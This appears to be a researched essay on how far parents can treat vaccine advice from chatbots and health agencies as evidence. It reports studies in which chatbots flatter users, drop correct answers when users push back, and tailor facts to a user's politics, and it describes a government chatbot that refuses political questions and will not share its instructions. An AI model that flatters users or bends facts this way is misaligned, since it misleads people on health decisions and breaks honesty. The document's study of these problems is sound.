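The direction of a company's interest also matters. A company that wanted to please Kennedy, or customers who distrust vaccines, would gain by making vaccines seem less safe, while one that sold its AI to drug manufacturers would gain by being reassuring. Suppose the first kind of pressure makes a chatbot call only 60% of safe vaccines safe, and 5% of unsafe ones. When this chatbot says "safe", the ratio is 12, because it is speaking against its developer's interest. Its warnings are much weaker evidence, with a ratio of only about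 2.4, because it says "unsafe" for 95% of unsafe vaccines but also for 40% of safe ones. A parent can rarely see all of a company's interests, so it is hard to know which of these corrections to make.

A source with different faults can still be useful. If the agency leans towards reassurance and the AI company leans towards doubt, a parent learns more when both call a vaccine safe than when two agencies that lean the same way do.

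Asking several chatbots reduces dependence on any one company only as far as the chatbots make different mistakes. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, while one person uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", the chicken is equally likely to be either, because everyone using the same method must give the same answer. This is true even if the millions never copied one another or met.

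Different companies' models may make similar mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

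Suppose a parent who thinks the vaccine is 50% likely to be safe asks three chatbots, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and all of them call it safe. If the chatbots' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 27 and the parent's estimate should rise to 96%. If they always make the same errors, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the estimate should rise only to 75%.

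## What happens when the AI tells people what they already believe?

A sycophantic chatbot copies the views of the person asking rather than those of medical experts, who have studied the question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot will probably agree that they are, and it will probably also agree if the same person asks whether films are getting shorter. It could likewise agree with a parent who hints at the answer they expect about a vaccine.

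### How training for approval produces agreement

Part of the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher on those predictions.

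Training a chatbot on people's choices between answers rewards accuracy only as far as those people can recognise it and prefer it. Someone comparing two answers about a rare side effect often can't tell which is right, but can easily tell which agrees with them. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people pick the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. A model trained to predict their choices will score agreement slightly higher, and a chatbot trained to raise that score can do so by agreeing whenever it gets the chance. A slight preference among the people choosing can then become a strong habit in the chatbot without anyone having asked for flattery.

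Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite evidence that people's choices sometimes favour agreement over truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, add that if users rate flattering answers highly after a model's release and the developer trains on those ratings, the next model will flatter more. They also point out that developers have little reason to stop this, since flattery keeps people using the product.

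### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that a child's rash came from a vaccine, and says so to an advisor. The value of the reply depends on how often the advisor agrees with people when they are right and when they are wrong.

| Advisor | Agrees with users who are right | Agrees with users who are wrong | Parent's estimate if it agrees | Parent's estimate if it disagrees |
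|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

The two advisors differ only in how they respond to people who are wrong, and those people don't know they are wrong. So a parent could easily mistake the first advisor for the second, and become 83% confident on evidence that justifies only 51% confidence.

The error grows if the parent keeps asking. If they treat each round of agreement as new evidence from a discerning advisor, three rounds would bring them to 99% confidence. Three rounds from the sycophantic advisor would justify only 54%, even if each round really were new evidence. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a study that modelled this kind of spiral. The study's imaginary user revised every belief perfectly rationally and still became falsely confident after talking to a sycophantic AI.

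### How easily a chatbot gives way

Naveed and Fain measured how much of this behaviour comes from instructions. They gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas:

- The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, and to change its answer only for a good reason.
- The soft-sycophantic persona had instructions to agree first and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had instructions never to say that the user was wrong.
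- The baseline had no extra instructions, so it shows roughly how the model normally behaves.

The researchers then put each persona through published tests. In one, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question. In another, the researchers presented the same personal conflict from each side and counted how often the persona told both people they were not at fault.

| Persona | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Correct after pressure from the user | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
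|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 19% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 25% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 41% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 63% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the comparison between personas is meaningful. All four personas were about equally accurate when users didn't push back, so the hard-sycophantic persona was abandoning correct answers when the user objected, not lacking knowledge.

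These results are close to the invented figures for the two advisors. Under pressure from a user who was wrong, the hard-sycophantic persona ended up wrong 91% of the time and the objective persona 18%. The baseline did so 40% of the time. If the baseline would also agree with 95% of users who are right, its agreement should raise a user's confidence from 50% to about 70%. This is a rough estimate, because most users don't argue as persistently as the simulated one did. But it suggests that an ordinary chatbot's agreement is some evidence that the user is right, though weaker evidence than it appears.

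### What users thought of the four personas

Naveed and Fain also had 200 Americans talk with one of the personas about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. Participants also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26).

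The two sycophantic personas did not beat the baseline on any of these ratings. Naveed and Fain suggest this may be because the baseline was already so agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, it matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. If that is right, a company gains little by making an agreeable chatbot even more flattering, but it may lose approval by making the chatbot more independent.

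The personas also made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. But people lost confidence more often after talking to the objective persona (14% of discussions) than after talking to the baseline (4%). In a second study, 198 people revised emails using a persona's feedback, and the final emails were of about the same quality whichever persona gave it.

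The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of policy, where there was often no correct answer, so the results don't show that people prefer false answers. They also changed the persona's manner along with its independence. They told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly and stop once it had made its point. Participants may have disliked its abruptness rather than its disagreement, and a chatbot could be independent without being abrupt.

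### Agreement feels like fairness

In other experiments, people do reward agreement itself. Cheng and colleagues began by showing that AI models often agree with users. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

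The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who got sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

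In the first of these experiments, however, the other group read a reply telling them that they were in the wrong, and they may simply have disliked the criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a neutral AI and giving every version the same instructions about tone. In that study, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, who tended to say that they felt understood and that the conversation was easy. People who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice.

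In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic one felt it gave them more certainty about what to do, but not more practical advice or new perspectives. People would report the same thing if their added confidence were unwarranted.

Flattery can also reduce trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites experiments in which people lost trust in an AI that was both agreeable and very friendly, because they found it insincere.

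*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views. The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A parent who distrusts a health agency and looks for a neutral source may therefore settle on one that agrees with them.

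In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots gave participants facts that supported their side, and others offered only validation. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes extreme, while the validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot that never compliments its users could therefore still make their views more extreme by giving them one-sided facts.

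### Do chatbots change medical facts to suit the user?

None of these experiments selected people for distrusting doctors or doubting vaccines. The closest evidence comes from simulated users. In January and February 2026, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, by having another AI model play users with five political outlooks (*AI Pandering*, 2026). One was a right-wing populist who distrusted institutions and believed that drug companies and regulators were financially compromised. Each simulated user argued with both chatbots about immigration, elections or vaccines. At the end of every conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions.

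ChatGPT said no practically every time when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whoever it had been talking to. Grok generally said no in more than 90% of cases, though this fell to between 85% and 90% with the populist in some conversations. Answers about elections varied much more. ChatGPT gave the populist a plain "no" only 60–70% of the time when asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. When it didn't give a plain "no", it tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence.

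This is fairly good news for the parent, but it covers only one blunt question about vaccines. A chatbot that firmly denies that vaccines do more harm than good might still give in to a parent who wants to delay a dose. Chatbots accommodated simulated users most when those users were confrontational and almost never gave ground, and a distrustful parent might well argue like that.

*AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and that their stated confidence in the same facts shifted with the user's apparent politics. Some of that movement may be harmless. For example, the populist also believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and a chatbot can agree with that without misstating evidence. Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds because real users reveal their politics less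 clearly than the simulated ones did.

Chatbots may do more to correct people than to confirm their views. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites the *Financial Times*'s data editor, who argues that AI tends to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgement. A chatbot could flatter people about their quarrels and still correct them about vaccines.

### False balance

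A chatbot can also please a sceptical user without agreeing, by presenting a poorly supported claim as if it had as much evidence as a well-supported one. An audit in *BMJ Open* put 250 health questions to five chatbots. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, and that one of the main faults was hedging that created false balance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

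False balance can push people towards 50% confidence in a claim, whatever they believed before. If a chatbot says "experts disagree" about every health controversy, the phrase is no evidence about any of them, but a parent may assume the chatbot says it only when the evidence is evenly divided. A parent who thought a vaccine was 20% likely to be safe would then become more confident in it, and one who thought it 95% likely would become less confident. However many good studies appeared, the chatbot would give the same answer, so neither parent would end up far from 50%.

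Balance can be very attractive to people who distrust mainstream sources. For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a simple chatbot, Infobot, that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four were mainstream and four opposed action on climate change, including two that alleged a secret plot. Users chose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each.

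The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. The believers trusted Infobot more (5.48 out of 7 versus 4.39), though the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They were also much keener to use such a chatbot again (5.86 versus 4.05). These believers were no more likely than the others to doubt that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged their views. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 23 people who believed in conspiracy theories about climate change and 35 who did not. The believers again trusted Infobot more (5.54 versus 4.54).

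Infobot did expose people to some mainstream material they might otherwise have avoided. Believers in the first study could have read only the alternative articles, but 55% of the articles they chose were mainstream. They spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, though. On one of these, they averaged 13 seconds, compared with 30 for the other group.

We can't tell how much of the trust came from the chatbot's balance. The study had no one-sided chatbot for comparison, and its instructions had already told participants that chatbots like the one in the study present a balanced selection from many sources. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

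Even if balance earns trust, that trust isn't warranted when the evidence is lopsided. Infobot would have shown four articles for each side whatever the evidence was, so trust based on its balance wouldn't fall if one side turned out to be wrong. Dubey told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation" if developers applied it carelessly.

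### What may follow the user, and what may not

An advisor that never accommodated its users would be a poor one, because good advice involves more than correcting people. Noshin and colleagues studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming replies for emotional support, and they conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Posts like these can't show whether the affirmation helped, and one user complained that ChatGPT had worsened their health anxiety by providing illness figures without question.

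It is reasonable for an advisor to adapt its tone, its starting point and the values it works from to the user, but not its factual claims or its confidence in them. It might begin with drug company profits when talking to one parent and with a friend's bad experience when talking to another. It can be gentle with a frightened parent and brisk with an impatient one.

An advisor can adapt to the user's values in the same way. The parent in the earlier example would accept a vaccine only if at least 99% sure it was safe, while the official needed to be only 90% sure. If the studies justify 97%, the advisor should say 97% to both, and can accept that the parent will decline for now. It would break the rule by saying 90% to please the parent, or 99.5% to persuade them.

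The rule also has to cover which facts the advisor selects. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that one-sided facts push people toward extreme views more than praise does, and those facts could all be true. One way to check is to imagine two parents with opposite politics exchanging the answers they received. The order and wording might differ, but both answers should give the same main risks, important figures and degree of confidence.

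Kindness can make the rule hard to keep. Suppose an unvaccinated child catches measles, and the parent asks whether the vaccine would have made any difference. "Probably not" would be comforting but false. The advisor can deal with the child's care first and acknowledge that the parent was trying to protect the child. But the parent has asked a direct question, and the true answer is that the vaccine would very probably have prevented the illness. That answer may also affect whether the child's younger sister gets vaccinated.

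The word "safe" is a harder case because it mixes facts with values. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in 1 child in 100,000. One parent calls a vaccine safe if the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and another only if it is below 1 in a million. An advisor could truthfully tell the first parent that the vaccine is safe and the second that it isn't, because the two answers use the same facts and differ only in the parent's standard.

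A sycophantic advisor could abuse this by choosing whatever standard makes the user right. To prevent that, the advisor should also apply the parent's standard to the alternative. Suppose refusing the vaccine leaves the child with a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm from measles. Refusal then also fails the second parent's standard, and by a wider margin than the vaccine does. An advisor that said only "not safe by your standard" would have misled the parent with a true statement.

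The parent might reply that harming a child by vaccinating is worse than failing to prevent a disease. The advisor can accept this value judgement, but it should add that, on these figures, refusing the vaccine makes sense only if the parent thinks harm caused by vaccinating is more than five times as bad as harm from failing to prevent the disease.

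## What happens when the AI repeats the official position?

A developer could have a chatbot repeat the national health agency's guidance to everyone, so that it doesn't change its facts to suit the user. A parent would learn nothing from it if they think the agency would call a vaccine safe even if it weren't. But many people give official guidance some weight, and there are good reasons to build an AI advisor around it.

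### The case for repetition

Official guidance condenses far more evidence than a parent could read. In the United States, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) traditionally reviews the studies on each vaccine, considers how common the disease is, and votes on what to recommend to the CDC. An AI that repeats the resulting guidance gives a parent, in one sentence, the product of months of specialist work.

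Agencies are also accountable. ACIP meets in public, the law requires its membership to be balanced, and people who think an agency has broken the rules can take it to court. When a chatbot reaches its own conclusion about a vaccine in a conversation, usually nobody but the user sees it or can object.

Repeating the official position also guards against the model's own mistakes. In the *BMJ Open* audit that found problems in half of chatbots' health answers, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions each about vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Vaccines were one of the chatbots' best subjects, but 11 of the 50 answers (22%) were still problematic. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that the chatbots sounded confident throughout and that none produced a fully accurate list of references. The researchers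 ran the test in February 2025, and newer models probably do better. But a parent still can't easily tell which answers are wrong, whereas an agency's specialists can check a page of guidance before anyone reads it.

Official material can also persuade people. In one trial, agency web pages did about as well as conversations with chatbots.

### An official voice can make people more careful

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, found that an official voice may even help people notice mistakes. In August 2024 they interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who look after mothers and newborns and encourage families to vaccinate. The workers saw mock WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health question in one of four voices. One was neutral, one described what most local health workers do, one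 told a story about a fellow health worker, and one spoke for the state health department.

About half of the answers were wrong. The workers said whether they would follow each one, and the researchers measured calibrated trust as the share of correct advice the workers followed minus the share of incorrect advice they followed, so someone who followed everything would score zero. The table shows the results for routine questions with clear answers, such as when to give a newborn the tuberculosis vaccine.

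| Chatbot's voice | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3% |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4% |

The pattern was similar for harder questions, such as what to do when a mother wants a hospital birth but her family objects. The workers followed 81.8% of the incorrect advice given in the health department's voice and all of the incorrect advice that came with a colleague's story.

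The workers nevertheless liked the official voice least. They preferred it in only 11 of 61 comparisons with another voice, but preferred the storytelling voice in 53 of 61. Many found the official voice strict and heavy. But one worker said the official voice made her slow down and compare the advice with what she already knew, which was how she spotted the mistake.

These results rest on few answers. The percentages imply that the workers saw only 11 incorrect answers from the health department on the routine questions, and followed one of them. The workers had an average of 15 years' experience, and the questions came from their training materials. The official tone prompted them to check the advice against their training, but a parent without medical training has much less to check it against. A parent who distrusts the department might also stop reading when they see its emblem.

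The official voice seems to have helped because the workers didn't simply defer to it. They nearly always rejected bad advice that the chatbot attributed to the health department.

### When the official position changes

A chatbot that repeats an agency's guidance can be no more reliable than that guidance, and recent US vaccine guidance has been unstable. For years, the CDC's website stated that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports, the agency changed the page to suggest that they might. The agency now called its old statement "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

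The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk and a note saying the heading remained because of an agreement with the Republican senator Bill Cassidy. A chatbot that quoted the heading and one that quoted the text below it would both have been repeating the official position.

The new wording gives a parent very little information, though it sounds cautious. No study can rule out an effect too small for it to detect, so the CDC could have written the same thing about a vaccine that had never caused autism. Nine months later, Kennedy's own research project on the causes of autism had still produced no evidence linking autism to vaccines, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

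The government also tried to shorten the list of vaccines it recommends for every child.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | President Trump tells the health department to compare the US schedule with those of similar countries |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of routinely recommended childhood immunizations from 17 to 11 |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks the cut |
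| 29 May 2026 | Trump directs the CDC and ACIP to update the schedule as far as the law permits |
| 10 August 2026 | Trump issues his own list, recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for all children |

Even the number before the cut is disputed. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* gives it as 17 immunizations, while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) gives it as 18 diseases.

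The government mainly argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any similar country. Trump's August order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), added that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through public trust and education instead of mandates. A comparison like this is a fair reason to re-examine a schedule, but it only shows what other governments recommend. Their reasons can be unrelated to whether a vaccine is safe for the child, as Britain's long delay over the chickenpox vaccine shows. Trump also blamed vaccines for autism when he signed the order, which doesn't mention autism.

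The August order did not change the legal schedule. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) explains that only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of ACIP, and the panel had not met since the March ruling. So by mid-August a parent could find conflicting federal recommendations. For example, the schedule that the judge had restored recommends the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, but Trump's list recommends it only for high-risk groups or when parents and their doctor choose it together. A chatbot instructed to "repeat the official position" would have to choose between them.

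### How courts and doctors responded

The March ruling came in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American paediatricians, and other medical groups. Kennedy had replaced all 17 members of ACIP. Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the law requiring a balanced panel and had appointed "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new panel's votes, including one to weaken the hepatitis B recommendation for newborns.

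The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why that block was legally justified. In a separate case, a California judge let a group of states continue their own challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

The lawsuits show the value of accountability, because outsiders got a change in official guidance reversed. But they took time, and for ten weeks a chatbot that repeated the CDC's schedule would have given parents advice that a judge then blocked. A court is also better at judging whether officials followed the rules than whether a newborn needs a particular vaccine, so parents still need someone to explain the medical evidence.

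The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) publishes its own vaccine recommendations, which now differ from the government's. According to Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations*, AAP president Andrew Racine said that the August order was "not based on 'gold-standard science'" and that dozens of studies involving millions of people had found no link between vaccines and autism. The American Medical Association, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and many other groups also issued statements. These groups draw on much the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Christian Medical and Dental Associations also criticised the changes, which may matter to a religious parent who suspects the other societies of political bias.

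A chatbot that can use only federal sources would leave most of this out. It could accurately report what the government recommends without telling the parent that most of the country's medical societies disagree.

### What is an agency's word worth?

Suppose an agency that follows the evidence would deny a link between a vaccine and autism 95% of the time if there is no link and 5% of the time if there is one. Its denial has a likelihood ratio of 19, which is enough to move a parent from 50% to 95% confidence that there is no link.

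Now suppose there is a 30% chance that politics decides the agency's position, and that when it does, the agency is equally likely to deny a link or suggest one, whatever the facts. The ratio falls to about 4.4, and the parent's estimate should rise only to just over 81%. The denial is still useful, but a moderate chance of political influence has removed most of its value as evidence.

The same discount applies when the agency warns of a link. A parent who ignored the CDC for years because it "always says vaccines are safe" has no better reason to believe it now that it suggests they may not be. The parent needs to know what evidence led to the new position, so a chatbot that reports new guidance should say whether it followed a new study, a change in how common the disease is, a different view of the risks, or the arrival of new officials.

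### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026, the day Kennedy told Americans to check their doctors' advice with AI, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot designed to repeat official information. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources".

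At first, the US government's new AI chatbot contradicted the president. Asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes a research group, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that the chatbot generally gave evidence-based answers even when government records contradicted Trump. These answers were unusually good evidence because they went against the interests of the administration that built the chatbot.

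The next day, the chatbot answered the same question by saying it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, called the change censorship. The chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever.

The chatbot's answers about the 2020 election were inconsistent, and the cause is unclear. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes how the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 a.m. but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting direct answers again. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that the election questions might be close to the model's limit for what is "too political", so whether it answers could be a matter of chance. Gemini and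 Grok might also treat the questions differently, or the site might have been reusing stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could explain the inconsistency but said that the site's hidden rules could also be steering answers towards what the president wants.

Nobody outside the project could tell which explanation was right, because the White House hadn't published the chatbot's instructions. When Lotz asked the chatbot about them, it refused to share them. Unexplained refusals are a particular problem for distrustful users. Suppose a user thinks that a government chatbot refuses 10% of the time when the truth suits the government and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If the user starts out 50% sure that the truth doesn't suit the government, one refusal raises that to 86%. The user can't know whether the chatbot actually refuses at random,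 in which case the refusal is no evidence either way.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, reports asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some things right and others wrong, and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A wrong answer could mean that the model misread an accurate page or faithfully repeated an inaccurate one. Limiting a chatbot to official sources reduces misreadings but does nothing about errors in the sources themselves.

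### The cost of overstating certainty

Even when official guidance is right, agencies can state it too strongly. In March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said in a television interview that the agency's data suggested people vaccinated against COVID-19 "do not carry the virus." The agency qualified the claim within days, and that summer many vaccinated people caught the virus. The vaccines still greatly reduced the risk of severe illness and death, but people who had expected complete protection had reason to feel misled. Critics can still use such overstatements against other vaccines.

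A single false reassurance can greatly reduce trust in an agency. Suppose a parent is 80% sure that an agency is candid. The parent thinks a candid agency would wrongly deny a side effect 2% of the time, and an agency that hides bad news would do so 40% of the time. If the parent then learns that the agency has wrongly denied a side effect, the parent's confidence that it is candid should fall from 80% to about 17%. The parent then has less reason to believe anything else the agency says, including its sound advice about measles. If the agency had said at the start that the side effect affects about 1 child in 100,000, the parent would have expected an occasional case.

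Agencies may worry that admitting such risks will put people off vaccination, and the best-known experiments on this suggest that the worry is partly justified. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark. Some were shown vague, reassuring messages, while others were shown messages that openly described either good or bad features of a vaccine. Being open about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

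An agency therefore gains little from being vague, but openness can do harm. If people refuse a good vaccine because its faults were accurately described, some of them may become ill, while the benefit of greater trust may come only with the next vaccine. The experiments measured reactions shortly after people read a message, so they can't show whether the extra trust lasts long enough to make up for the lost vaccinations.

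Kerr and colleagues (2022) found a smaller drawback to balanced messages in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that covered benefits, harms and gaps in the evidence. On COVID-19 vaccines, they trusted the two messages about equally on average, and their intention to get vaccinated did not differ. On nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive message left people more supportive of nuclear power.

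On both subjects, people who started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one. An AI advisor most needs to reach these people if it is to help those who distrust experts. A chatbot that copies an agency's persuasive wording may therefore lose trust it could have kept by presenting the same evidence more fully.

Here, a balanced message gives each benefit and harm the weight the evidence supports, so a vaccine with large benefits and rare harms should still look like a good choice.

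### Can openness damage trust?

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can destroy trust that was well placed. In outline, his argument is:

1. People trust scientists partly because they believe that scientists work in a certain way.
2. Many people have a mistaken idea of how good science works. For example, they may expect scientists to agree about everything and to have no personal stake in their theories.
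3. Openness shows them real science, which includes arguments, rivalry and judgement calls.
4. They may then conclude that the scientists are unreliable, even when the scientists are doing their job well.

One of his examples is "Climategate". In 2009, someone published emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. One email mentioned a "trick" for presenting temperature data, which many readers took as a confession of fraud, but official inquiries found none. If those readers stopped believing reliable scientists, seeing more of the scientists' work left them worse informed.

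Suppose a vaccine panel votes 9 to 5 to recommend giving a dose at 12 months instead of 15. A parent who reads only the vote count might conclude that five experts think the vaccine is unsafe, when all 14 think children should have it and disagree only about the timing.

The obvious reply to John is to explain the vote. A press release can't easily do this for millions of people with different misunderstandings, but a chatbot can ask what worries the parent about the vote and explain what the five members objected to. John's argument depends on people keeping their mistaken idea of science, so an advisor that can correct that idea during the conversation weakens the argument considerably. This may not always work, because some people will hear the explanation as an excuse.

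Secrecy also has risks. One of the Climategate inquiries cleared the researchers of dishonesty but criticised them for not being open enough about their data. Their earlier reluctance to share it probably made the emails look worse. An agency that hides its disagreements takes the same risk, since a leak would reveal both the disagreements and the concealment.

A deeper objection is that trust that depends on hiding things may not be warranted, even if the source is reliable. If an agency showed the public only its successes, people would keep trusting it even if its work got worse. John could answer that the public doesn't have to see everything as long as someone independent does. Most people have never read an aircraft inspection report, but they can reasonably trust an airline if inspectors would ground unsafe planes.

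That answer works only while the inspectors are independent, and the lawsuit over ACIP was partly about that independence. It also supports much less secrecy than John's argument might seem to. An agency could leave its internal emails out of a leaflet because most readers would misunderstand them, but that wouldn't justify an AI advisor denying a known side effect to a parent who asks about it.

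## Do conversations with AI change vaccine-hesitant minds?

Chatbots that talk to parents about vaccines are an alternative to doctors, nurses and leaflets, which have had mixed results over decades. Since 2022, researchers have run several trials to measure how much chatbots change people's views on vaccines, their intentions and, less often, their behavior.

### What people have managed without AI

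Correcting a false belief doesn't always make someone more willing to vaccinate. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control group or one of four messages about the MMR vaccine. The messages were an explanation that no evidence links the vaccine to autism, a description of the diseases it prevents, pictures of children with those diseases, and the story of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of them made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child.

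The message about autism reduced the belief that vaccines cause it. But among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the share who said they were very likely to vaccinate fell from about 70% to 45%. They may have accepted the correction and then thought of other objections. Later experiments have seldom found corrections backfiring like this. The fall may therefore have been a chance result in a small group, but even so, a parent can stop believing a myth and still not want the vaccine.

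Talking with parents seems to work better than sending them a message. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method that began in addiction treatment, the counsellor asks open questions, listens, offers information only with permission and leaves the decision to the other person. Gagneur and colleagues (2018) offered new mothers in a Quebec maternity ward a session of about 20 minutes. At seven months, the share of babies up to date with their vaccines was about 7 percentage points higher than among babies whose mothers had no session. The researchers compared 1,140 babies with 1,249 others but didn't assign the mothers at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, they measured actual vaccinations over several months, which hardly any chatbot trial has done.

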